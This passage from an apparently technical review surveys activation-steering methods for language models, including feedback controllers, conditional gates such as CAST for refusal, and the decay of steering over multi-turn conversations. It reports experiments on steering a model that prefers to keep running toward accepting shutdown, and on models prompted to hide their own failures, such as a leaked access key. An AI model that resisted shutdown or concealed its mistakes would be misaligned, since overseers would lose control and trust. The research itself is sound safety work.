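For toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts, repeated the test five times, and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity, which is high when the text is improbable under another language model, Mistral 7B. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, with perplexity in parentheses. "Offline PID" is the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and "online PID" is Setpoint-PID.

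| Model | Unsteered | Offline PID | Online PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40% (8.89) | 1.50% (12.66) | 0.04% (191.95) | 0.04% (11.88) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40% (8.96) | 0.34% (12.67) | 0.66% (375.94) | 0.12% (22.35) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% (6.74) | 0.70% (7.59) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.12% (8.35) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% (8.30) | 3.52% (8.99) | 0.60% (8.17) | 0.12% (9.01) |
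| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64% (7.65) | not tested | 2.32% (6.66) | 1.12% (7.89) |

On Llama 3 8B, Activation-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 51 per thousand to about one. Perplexity rose from 6.74 to 8.35, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not fall. The paper describes the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold across all models, but its figures range from 5-fold for the 70B model to 110-fold for the 1B model.

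Measuring online helped most clearly on Qwen 2.5 14B, where online PID cut toxicity by more than 80% and offline PID had no effect. On Llama 3 8B, the two were nearly equal. The integral and derivative terms seem to matter less than measuring online. Compared with a purely proportional method that also computes its vectors offline, offline PID was about as good on Llama 3 8B (0.70% against 0.72%) and worse on Gemma 2 2B (0.86% against 0.50%). Nguyen and colleagues, however, had reported consistent gains from all three terms in their own experiments.

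Online PID badly degraded the text of the two small models, raising perplexity to 192 and 376. Activation-LQR avoided this on the 1B model, but perplexity on Qwen 2.5 3B was still two and a half times the unsteered value. Low perplexity can also indicate a problem. Under online PID, the 70B model's perplexity fell below its normal level, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 77% to 61%, which suggests repetition.

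The truthfulness test used questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. Activation-LQR raised Qwen 2.5 14B's score from 53.2 to 76.3 but lowered its MMLU score from 78.8 to 71.7. Online PID reached 61.5 and lost only 2.9 points on MMLU. ODESteer, a method that treats steering as a differential equation, may offer the best trade-off of the three, with a truthfulness score of 71.6 and an MMLU score of 78.1. On Llama 3 8B, Activation-LQR and online PID had nearly equal truthfulness scores of 63.6 and 63.0.

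There are two reasons to treat the truthfulness figures with some caution. The steering directions came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version used for the test. Unless the researchers held some questions out, the directions may partly encode the answers. Some baseline results also look like copying errors, because the truthfulness scores for offline PID are identical for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in every digit, including the margins of error.

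### The same setpoint with different results

A second toxicity test shows that controllers with the same setpoint can produce toxic text at different rates. The test used only highly toxic prompts, on which Llama 3 8B produced toxic text 39.7% of the time, and varied $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, both controllers aimed for the same projections, but toxicity was 2.7% under online PID and 13.2% under Activation-LQR.

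Part of the difference is by design, because Activation-LQR balances the error against the size of the push and stops short of the setpoint when getting closer would take too large a push. The projection a user gets by setting $\lambda$ to 1 therefore also depends on the cost weights. The two controllers also push in different directions, so they could produce different text even when their projections are equal.

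At higher values of $\lambda$, online PID became incoherent on Llama 3 8B at 1.5, while Activation-LQR reached 1.3% toxicity at 2.5 and kept most of the variety of words. The same $\lambda$ means a weaker intervention in Activation-LQR, so this result alone doesn't show that it does less damage. Results were mixed when the methods were compared at settings with similar toxicity. On Qwen 2.5 14B, both methods could eliminate toxic text in the test, and Activation-LQR kept 76% of word pairs distinct against 67% for online PID. On Gemma 2 2B, online PID had slightly lower toxicity (0.4% against 1.0%) and slightly more variety (58% against 56%).

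The same $\lambda$ also has different effects for different concepts. In another test, Skifstad and colleagues used one $\lambda$ to steer stories that began "Once upon a time" toward football and churches at the same time.

| $\lambda$ | Stories with football | Stories with churches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

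Both concepts became more common with each increase in the setting, as intended, but a setting of 1.0 gave 61% for one concept and 18% for the other. Someone who wanted half of all stories to mention churches would have to try several settings to find the right one, then repeat the search for the next concept. Hewitt's vector, which produces four different behaviors at four strengths, is an extreme version of the same problem. A controller could hold the projection perfectly at any of the four values, but the user couldn't tell from the value which behavior to expect.

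Feedback over layers also has no memory of the reply, even when the controller applies the law again at every token. Earlier text does affect the reading, because attention carries information from it into the current activation. But the controller keeps no count of how toxic or how formal the reply has been so far. If a reply has been far too formal for three paragraphs and the current token happens to read normally, the controller pushes no harder than it would at the first word. An integral term over tokens would supply that memory, although it would need a measurement of the text itself to be of much use. (Controllers for agents, which can measure progress between steps, face a different version of this problem.)

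### A weight edit that works like feedback

A feedback law can also be written into a model's weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights without training. Before the edit, the small model tended to repeat the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The edit raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit from 93% to 33%.

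*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) shows algebraically why this belongs with the controllers above. Astra wrote only four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The loop direction $r$ is again a difference in means, taken between the average activations of the two versions.

Astra then edited the output matrices of the MLPs in two layers. Such a matrix $W$ multiplies the MLP's internal activation $h$, and the result $Wh$ goes into the residual stream. Each column $w_j$ of the matrix points partly along the loop direction. The edit changes that part:

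$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(r^\top w_j)\,r$$

Every edited column changes by a multiple of $r$, so the whole change to the matrix is $\Delta W = r\,s^\top$, where $s$ collects the multiples. At each token, the edited layer therefore adds an extra

$$\Delta W\,h = (s^\top h)\,r$$

to the residual stream. The direction is fixed, and the strength is a linear reading of the current activation. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, a post written with three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, argues on these grounds that the edit is a form of activation steering, and calls $s$ a "sensing vector".

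In control theory, Astra's edit is called linear state feedback. Activation-LQR has the same structure plus a constant push. Its law expands into a constant term, $\beta_k^* K_k v_k$, and a term that depends on the reading, $-(v_k^\top z_k)K_k v_k$. Astra's edit has no constant term, so it has no setpoint to choose, and a reading of zero produces no push. It also takes its reading inside the MLP rather than from the residual stream.

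The best gain was surprisingly high. With $\alpha = 1$, an edited column no longer writes anything along the loop direction. With $\alpha = 6$, a column that would have added 2 now subtracts 10. Barry lists the accuracies that Astra measured on training problems while it searched:

| Edit to the two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
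| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Stronger edits probably helped because other layers also write along the loop direction, and the edited layers offset their contribution. If the two edited layers were the only source of the loops, removing what those two layers contributed should have been enough.

Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours designing the sensor by choosing its columns and gain. Barry turned this search into an optimization problem that takes about a minute to solve. The solution is a sensing vector that reads strongly negative on looping tokens and near zero on productive ones, using as few columns as possible. With Astra's direction and only 8 columns per layer, Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. ZhiW trained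 the sensing vector instead and also improved on Astra's edit. Both kept the same direction, so the gains came only from better measurement.

A control law that acts within single forward passes could reduce looping, even though looping unfolds over many tokens. This makes sense if the repetition shows up in every token's activation. Looping text then raises the controller's reading, the controller's push makes the model more likely to stop repeating itself, and the reading falls once the text moves on. In this case, reapplying the law at every token amounts to feedback on the looping itself, because the reading happens to track it.

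This result doesn't show that feedback was necessary. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a small number of weights in the same model and found that the changes concentrated on channels whose values hardly vary. Changing the weights of a constant channel has the same effect as adding a constant vector, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, a form of open-loop steering, matched the accuracy of such an edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edits scored 39.5%, against 6.7% for Astra's. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, against about 46% for the trained edits. Combining the two, with the trained edit at half strength, scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so fixed steering and feedback evidently correct partly different problems.

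Turning off the small model's long reasoning, which is off by default, is even simpler and works about as well as either edit alone. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model then scores 44% to 52% with the same token limit. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the math score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

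## Deciding when to steer

A fixed steering vector changes every reply, including the many that needed no correction. Conditional steering adds a gate, a rule that sets how much of the push to apply according to a measurement:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $g$ is the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. An on-off gate takes only the values 0 and 1, while a scaled gate can also take any value in between. LiSeCo already contains a gate, because its push is zero inside the allowed region. Activation capping does too, because it limits a projection only when it leaves a set range. Most of the methods below measure along one direction and push along another. This is reasonable because a direction that reveals a behavior may fail to change it.

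### A condition vector and a behavior vector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, a gate that later papers use as a baseline. It needs two vectors. The condition vector $c$ comes from contrasting prompts inside and outside some category, such as harmful requests. The behavior vector $v$ is an ordinary steering vector, in this case one for refusal. The rule is

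$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h,\, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation along $c$, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The cosine between a vector and its own projection is never negative. It equals $|\cos(h, c)|$, so the gate responds to how closely the activation lines up with $c$, but not to whether it points the same way or the opposite way. (Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which leaves this symmetry in place.)

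A grid search on training prompts sets the layer to check, the similarity threshold, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule checks layer 7 and steers when the similarity is below 0.048. Flipping the comparison steers exactly the prompts that the original rule does not, so a developer can make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions. A rule can also combine several conditions with "or".

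For the main test, Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of everyday instructions. They then measured refusals on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → with CAST | Harmless prompts refused, before → with CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
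| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same kind of refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests too. The three gated models came close to Llama 2 13B Chat, whose safety training leads it to refuse 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The harmful and harmless prompts were fairly easy to tell apart, though, because everyday instructions seldom resemble harmful requests. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

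### Reading the prompt once

Lee and colleagues' general description allows the condition to appear in the generated text, but their implementation checks only once, during the first pass over the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the method steers the model at every token of the reply. The check adds almost no computation. Engineers call this feedforward control. A heating system with only an outdoor thermometer is another example, since it can respond to cold weather before the house cools but can't respond to an open window. Checking only the prompt misses harmful replies to harmless-looking prompts, and the steering continues even after the model has refused.

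Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also set a gate once, at the last token of the prompt, but they measure whether the prompt resembles the data behind the steering method. Let $r$ be the share of held-out reference prompts that resemble the data more closely than the new prompt does. The gate is

$$g = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right)$$

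With $p = 0.9$, a prompt gets the full push if at least 10% of the reference prompts resemble the data less than it does, half the push if 5% do, and no push if none do. About a tenth of prompts therefore get a weaker push even in the intended use, which lowers the average strength by about 5%. A second factor, recomputed at every token, weakens the push when the activation already points in the desired direction.

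Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate based on distances to the nearest training examples and added it to four steering methods for truthfulness. On Llama 3.1 8B, scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to those of the unsteered model, while truthfulness scores were 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than with ungated steering. Such a gate protects unrelated tasks, but it would leave an unfamiliar kind of attack unsteered, which is a serious drawback for a safety measure.

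### Reading every token

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSAS, which recomputes the gate $g$ at every token and every steered layer. It sets $g$ to a probe's estimate of the probability that the activation belongs to the undesired behavior. At a strength of 2, DSAS adds $1.8v$ when that probability is 0.9 and $0.1v$ when it is 0.05. DSAS can also scale other steering methods by mixing the original and steered activations, with $g$ as the weight on the steered one.

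For toxicity, the researchers trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They had no labels for single tokens, so they trained on each sentence's average activation and applied the probes to individual tokens. Each layer's probe reads an activation that earlier layers have already steered, so its gate closes as the earlier steering takes effect. This creates feedback across layers, with the usual risk that the probe's reading falls before the model's behavior changes.

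The table gives the lowest share of toxic continuations that each method reached while keeping damage to the model within fixed limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text could rise by at most 5%, and the score on the knowledge test MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
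| Steering vector, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Steering vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

On Gemma, CAST did much worse than a vector that was always on. DSAS improved on the constant vector in all three models because its gate limits the damage to other text, which allows a stronger push. At the same strength, toxicity is slightly higher with DSAS than with the constant vector, since the gate also weakens the push on toxic text. DSAS also requires the user to supply a set of neutral sentences, and generation is about 2% to 6% slower than with the constant vector.

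### Gates for single dimensions

When their gates open, CAST and DSAS apply the whole steering vector, even to coordinates of the activation that carry no information about the behavior or already have acceptable values. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two filters that leave those coordinates unchanged.

A fixed filter keeps only coordinates whose values differ reliably between desired and undesired examples. With 700 examples of each, a coordinate passes only if its AUC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. A second filter, recomputed at every token, models the coordinate's values in each set as a bell curve. It allows a push only if the current value is more likely under the curve for undesired examples.

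If the two curves are equally wide, the second filter steers a coordinate only when its value is closer to the undesired mean than to the desired one. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 in undesired examples and 0 in desired ones, so the steering vector's entry is −2. At a strength of 1 with the token gate fully open, a value of 1.1 moves to −0.9, while a value of 0.9 stays where it is. Steering is in effect switched on or off separately for each coordinate, so two nearly identical activations can end up far apart. A push proportional to the error would avoid this jump.

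With the same kind of damage budget as before, DSAS alone lowered the toxicity of Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and DSAS with both filters lowered it to 0.48%. The second filter on its own reached 1.26%, so it accounts for most of the gain. Removing a concept such as "baby" or "church" from the text proved harder. Adding the filters to CAST reduced the concept's presence from 65% to 49% of its unsteered level in Gemma, but only from 67% to 61% in Qwen 3 1.7B. The extra cost is small, a few arithmetic operations per coordinate and six stored vectors. (Fereidouni and colleagues describe CAST as a gate on the current activation at each token, so their CAST results may not apply to the version that checks only the prompt.)

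*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also steers only the most informative coordinates, but chooses them in advance. It scales each one instead of adding a fixed amount, so coordinates near zero barely move.

### Testing the push before keeping it

None of these gates measures whether the push worked. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) adds that check. The model reads a scenario and chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. A classifier first estimates the probability that the scenario involves a shutdown. If that probability is at least 0.45 and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries up to five pushes, ranging in size from 1% to 20% of the activation's length.

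It keeps the weakest push that switches the answer to STOP, as long as the combined probability of the two valid answers stays at or above 0.5 and drops by no more than 0.02. If no push meets these conditions, the original answer stands. This is feedback on the model's actual answer, at least for a single token.

The policy was very selective and rarely changed the model's answer. In the held-out test, the classifier detected 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios. Davaripour presented each scenario with the answers in both orders, which gave 84 detected cases where the model preferred KEEP. The policy switched two of these to STOP. In both cases, the model had chosen STOP when the answers came in the other order, so steering mainly resolved an inconsistency.

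The classifier also raised false alarms on 8 of 96 control scenarios, but no answer to a control question changed. This may be because a push passes only if it produces the answer STOP, which the control questions don't have. The policy needs up to five extra passes through the model and a question with known answer options. For free text, it would have to generate several replies and have each one judged. Davaripour notes that a fair baseline would need the same number of attempts, since part of the effect may come from trying several times.

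### Random skipping as a baseline

A gate changes both the timing and the number of pushes. Fewer pushes usually do less damage, so a gated method can beat constant steering even if its timing doesn't help. Isolating the effect of timing requires comparing the gate with a method that skips the same share of pushes at random.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) added a vector at paragraph breaks to reduce double-checking in Qwen3-1.7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, possibly because steering also removed checks that would have caught errors.

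To preserve those checks, Vitenko trained a probe to predict at each break whether a useful check would follow, meaning one that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The probe's AUC was 0.84. Whenever the probe predicted a useful check, a gate left that break and the next three unsteered. The control condition also left runs of four breaks unsteered, but started them at random. The gate left 27.8% of breaks unsteered, and random skipping left 28.2%.

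| On 400 hard mathematics questions | Probe gate | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per reply | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks per reply | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The accuracy difference is within the margin of error (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6 points), but the difference in tokens is clear. Using the probe for timing lost about a third of the token savings without measurably improving accuracy. The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones.

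An AUC of 0.84 was too low for a reliable gate because useful checks follow only about 0.5% of breaks. On unsteered text, the probe fired at 10% of breaks and caught 37% of the useful checks. These rates imply that only about one firing in fifty was correct (0.5% × 37% ÷ 10% ≈ 2%). Vitenko tested one gate of this kind and does not conclude that selective steering is impossible.

The main experiments on CAST, DSAS, GAPS and Dalili and colleagues' method include no random gate, and neither does Davaripour's. This matters little for CAST, because a random gate would steer equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, so it couldn't produce refusal rates of 90.7% for harmful prompts and 2.2% for harmless ones. For DSAS, the results suggest that the gate separates toxic prompts from Wikipedia text, but not that it finds the right tokens within a toxic reply, since a gate that stayed fully open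 throughout such replies might do just as well.

For GAPS, the matching control would steer the same number of randomly chosen coordinates. Fereidouni and colleagues did compare their second filter with a simpler one, which steers any coordinate whose value is in the typical range for undesired examples. The second filter did better in all eight settings, but the two may have steered different numbers of coordinates.

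### An error budget

A short calculation shows what a gate's error rates mean in use. The rates here are invented. Suppose that 1% of replies show some bad behavior, that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of good replies, and that a push corrects a bad reply 80% of the time. Out of 100,000 replies:

| Policy | Bad replies left | Good replies disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1,000 | 0 |
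| Steering every reply | 200 | 99,000 |
| Gated steering | 240 | 1,980 |
| Random gate, same number of pushes | 977 | 2,901 |

The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 bad replies, and the push corrects 760 of those. Of the 240 that remain, the detector missed 50 and the push failed on 190. A perfect detector would reduce the remaining bad replies only to 200, while raising the push's success rate from 80% to 90% would reduce them to 145.

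The gate leaves about 97,000 more good replies unsteered than constant steering does, but it also results in 40 more bad replies. Two thirds of the replies it steers were already good, and it steers 2.6 good replies for every bad one it corrects. If the behavior were ten times rarer, that ratio would rise to 26. Steering a good reply doesn't necessarily make it bad, but if it did so even 5% of the time, it would add 99 bad replies to the existing 240.

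The same arithmetic applies to the refusal rates measured for CAST. If 1% of requests were harmful, CAST would refuse two to five additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one, depending on the model.

If a gate operates at every token, a false alarm rate of 2% applies to each token rather than to each reply. In a good reply of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.98^{300}$, or 99.8%, if the errors were independent. Disturbing only 2% of such replies would require a rate of about 1 in 15,000 tokens. Real errors cluster, and a push at one token does less harm than a push throughout the reply, so the actual damage could be much smaller.

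## What happens to steering over a long conversation

Steering a model at even a single token can affect its later replies. The change stays in the KV cache and in any words it altered, and the model uses both in every later turn. Ordinary steering is also applied again at each new token. Most steering experiments score only one reply, so they can't show whether the effect grows, holds or fades over a conversation.

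### How earlier pushes carry over

An attention head's output is a weighted average of the values it reads from earlier tokens. Let $w_j$ be the weight of token $j$ before normalization and $v_j$ its value, so the output is $\sum w_j v_j / \sum w_j$. Adding a token with weight $w_p$ and value $v_p$ to the prompt adds a term to both sums. Steering can have the same effect by changing the weight $w$ and value $v$ of a token that is already there to

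$$w' = w + w_p, \qquad v' = \frac{w\,v + w_p\,v_p}{w + w_p}$$

because both sums then change by the same amounts as with the extra token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives conditions under which steering one existing token and adding one prompt token produce exactly the same output from an attention head. Away from those conditions, the paper's bound on the mismatch grows linearly with the distance. A steered token in the cache can therefore influence later turns much as an extra instruction would, and ten steered replies of 300 tokens leave 3,000 of them. (The match covers one head's output, so it doesn't contradict the proof by Mishra and colleagues that no prompt reproduces a steered model's activations.)

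*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of steering's effect can pass through the cache. Llama 3.3 70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when its system prompt told it to hide its own mistakes, compared with 93 under an honest system prompt. Under the first prompt, adding an honesty vector to the reply's tokens raised the score only to 38, while adding it to the prompt's tokens as well raised it to 75. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore depended on steering the prompt, which affects the reply almost entirely through cached keys and values.

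If part of the steering effect carries over from each turn to the next, the effect can grow even when the push stays constant, as in the toy equation for a reply that drifts off topic. With a push of 1 per turn, the effect levels off at 2 if half of it carries over, and reaches 10 by the tenth turn if all of it does. In either case, someone who chose the strongest push that leaves the first reply fluent would soon be outside the working range.

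*Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this build-up and then tested moving the intervention to the attention mechanism. The move reduced the drift in coherence by about nine tenths, from −18.6 to −1.9.

Another option is to steer less often. In tests on four models and five tasks, *One Token Can Be Enough* found that short interventions, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more general ability than steering every token, with comparable control of the behavior. Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value cache only once. The effect of that edit can't compound, because cached keys and values don't pass through the layers again, but it may weaken as each new turn adds tokens that compete with the edited ones for attention.

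### Twenty turns with one concept

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested whether a cleaner steering vector lasts longer. A difference in means can pick up the topic or style of its examples along with the concept, and steering then adds these to every token. The paper's method, CCS, starts from the difference between the target concept's mean activation $\mu_t$ and the average $\mu_G$ of all the concepts' means. It keeps only the part that lies in a subspace where the target's activations vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little:

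$$v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

Here $P_t$ is the projection onto that subspace. To test the idea, the researchers drew about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The unprojected vector's score fell by 46%, while CCS's fell by 12%.

The long test used 30 conversations with Qwen3-8B per method, covering five concepts such as islands or drug regulation. Each conversation opened with a request, followed by 19 fixed follow-up messages that made sense only in the context of the earlier replies. The researchers chose each method's settings using only the first turn. A judge model rated every reply for the concept and for fluency, and the table shows the share that scored at least 1 out of 2, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

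| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference in means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

(Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activations so that their distribution resembles that of the target concept.)

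With the system prompt, the concept faded but the text stayed fluent. With the CCS and difference-in-means steering vectors, the concept stayed about as common as before but the text got worse, as one would expect if the effects of repeated steering accumulate.

CCS ended nine points ahead of the system prompt, a narrow lead for 30 conversations on five concepts. The judge didn't rate whether later replies answered the question, so a fluent reply about islands could count as a success even if it ignored the user's question. In the paper's single-reply test on the same benchmark, which includes that rating, prompting beat CCS on all three models.

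The paper attributes the decline of the other vectors to the persistent cache. However, the model's own repetitive text also stays in its context, and that alone could keep a loop going. Recomputing the cache without steering after each reply would separate the two causes. If fluency still fell, the visible text would be responsible. For conversations beyond 20 turns, the paper suggests reducing the steering strength over time.

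### Ten unrelated requests

Steering can also fade. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter to imitate the model's own response to a written instruction, at a level $\alpha$ that the user can set. The training target combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary prompting, and at $\alpha = 2$ it exaggerates the instruction's effect. While the model runs, the adapter predicts a direction and a threshold for each token, and pushes the activation in that direction only if it falls short of the threshold.

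For each of 100 new concepts, the researchers joined ten separate benchmark requests into one conversation. Prompting stated the concept once, in the first message, while the adapter steered every token at $\alpha = 2$. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept score changed as follows:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt, stated once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

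A model with no steering scored about 0.16, so the prompt had lost almost all its effect by turn 10. The adapter kept more of its effect, but over turns 2 to 10 it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone.

The adapter had trained only on single replies, so activations late in a conversation differed from those it had trained on. To fix this, the researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. The overall score, which also counts fluency and whether the reply answers the request, then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original adapter's score had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. The retrained adapter has the same architecture, so the original's decline came from training on short contexts, and the model could still have been steered toward the wanted behavior in later turns. The fix tripled the training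 time to 12 GPU-hours.

Prompting can be fixed with even less effort, by repeating the instruction in every message. This raised its overall score at turn 10 from 0.25 to 1.34, about level with the retrained adapter. Combining the repeated instruction with the original adapter gave 1.47. Comparing steering with a prompt that appears only once therefore makes steering look better than it would against a repeated prompt.

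The prompt's effect also faded much faster here than in the 20-turn test, where it still worked in 71% of replies at the end. That test used a system prompt that asked for the concept "throughout your responses", and the follow-ups stayed on one subject. Here the prompt was part of the first of ten unrelated requests, so the model may have applied it only to that request.

### When the user pulls the other way

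A real user also has preferences, which may conflict with the steering. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user who argued for a value, while they steered the assistant toward the same value or its opposite. The opposing pairs were self-direction versus security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) versus power. Each conversation lasted ten turns.

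After every reply, a linear probe scored both values. Alignment at turn $t$, written $A_t$, is the standardized score for one value minus that for the other. The researchers computed it in a separate pass over the finished text, so steering couldn't raise it directly. They reported the average of $A_t$ over the conversation and the net drift, $A_{10} - A_1$.

The average of $A_t$ over a conversation can hide an early drop. In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to favor self-direction while the user argued for security. $A_t$ started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. The average was still positive, which could suggest that the prompt had more influence than the user throughout. If the last nine turns averaged 0.25, the overall average would be about 0.44, and the first turn would account for almost half of it.

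The prompt wearing off explains at most part of this decline, because unsteered conversations drift too. When neither the user nor the assistant had instructions, Qwen3-14B drifted by −0.87 on this pair of values and by +0.97 on the other. The fair comparison is with conversations in which only the user had instructions. The table shows the net drift when the user argued for security and the assistant had no steering, a system prompt for self-direction, or a steering vector for self-direction.

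| Model | User only | With system prompt | With steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −1.18 | −1.96 | −1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | −0.73 | −0.10 |

Subtracting the first column leaves the change in the effect of steering. For Qwen, the system prompt lost 0.78 of its effect over the conversation and the vector lost 0.17. For the 70B model, the losses were 0.76 and 0.13. For the 8B model, however, the prompt became slightly more effective and the vector slightly less. The steered text stayed coherent in this condition, so the vector's effect did last longer than the prompt's on two of the three models.

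When the researchers instead steered toward security and the user argued for self-direction, the vectors made the models' text less coherent. Qwen's coherence score was 21.5 out of 100, compared with 83.5 in unsteered conversations. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 28.4 and the 70B model's to 77.8, as the models got stuck in repetitive loops. A probe may still detect the intended value in such text, so a stable probe reading doesn't show that the reply is usable.

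Liscio and colleagues also tried two adaptive methods. One weakens the vector when the activation already points in the intended direction. This raised Qwen's coherence from 21.5 to 35.2, which is still very poor. The other uses a judge model to check each reply and insert a reminder when the reply drifts from the target value. With both sides favoring power, these reminders kept Llama 3.1 8B on the intended side to the end, whereas a fixed system prompt had lost its effect by turn 7. For self-direction and security, the reminders worked no better than the fixed prompt.

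When the two sides of a conversation disagreed, the value that the unsteered model already favored came out ahead in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether the assistant or the user was on that side. The probe is only moderately accurate, and the researchers didn't check it against human judgments, so small differences mean little. Still, a method that pushes toward a model's existing bias may look far more powerful than it is, and testing both directions would reveal this.

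### Restoring honesty and compassion

Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed vector with two methods that push only when a token's projection $\rho$ falls below a boundary $m$. The boundary comes from a classifier that separates good from bad replies. One method moves the projection to a target well inside the good range. The other reflects it across the boundary:

$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

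With $\alpha = 1$, a token 1 below the boundary ends up 1 above it. The researchers used $\alpha = 3$ for compassion and $\alpha = 4$ for honesty, which would move the same token to 5 and 7 above the boundary, respectively. The push is still small for tokens close to the boundary, whereas the target method gives them a sudden jump.

For the long tests, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talked to each other. One played the assistant, with a malicious system prompt and steering to counteract it. The other played the user, without steering, and could react to the assistant's replies. In 20 conversations of five turns, the user questioned the assistant about a failure it was trying to hide, such as publishing a secret access key. In another 40 conversations of ten turns, the user was in distress and the system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive.

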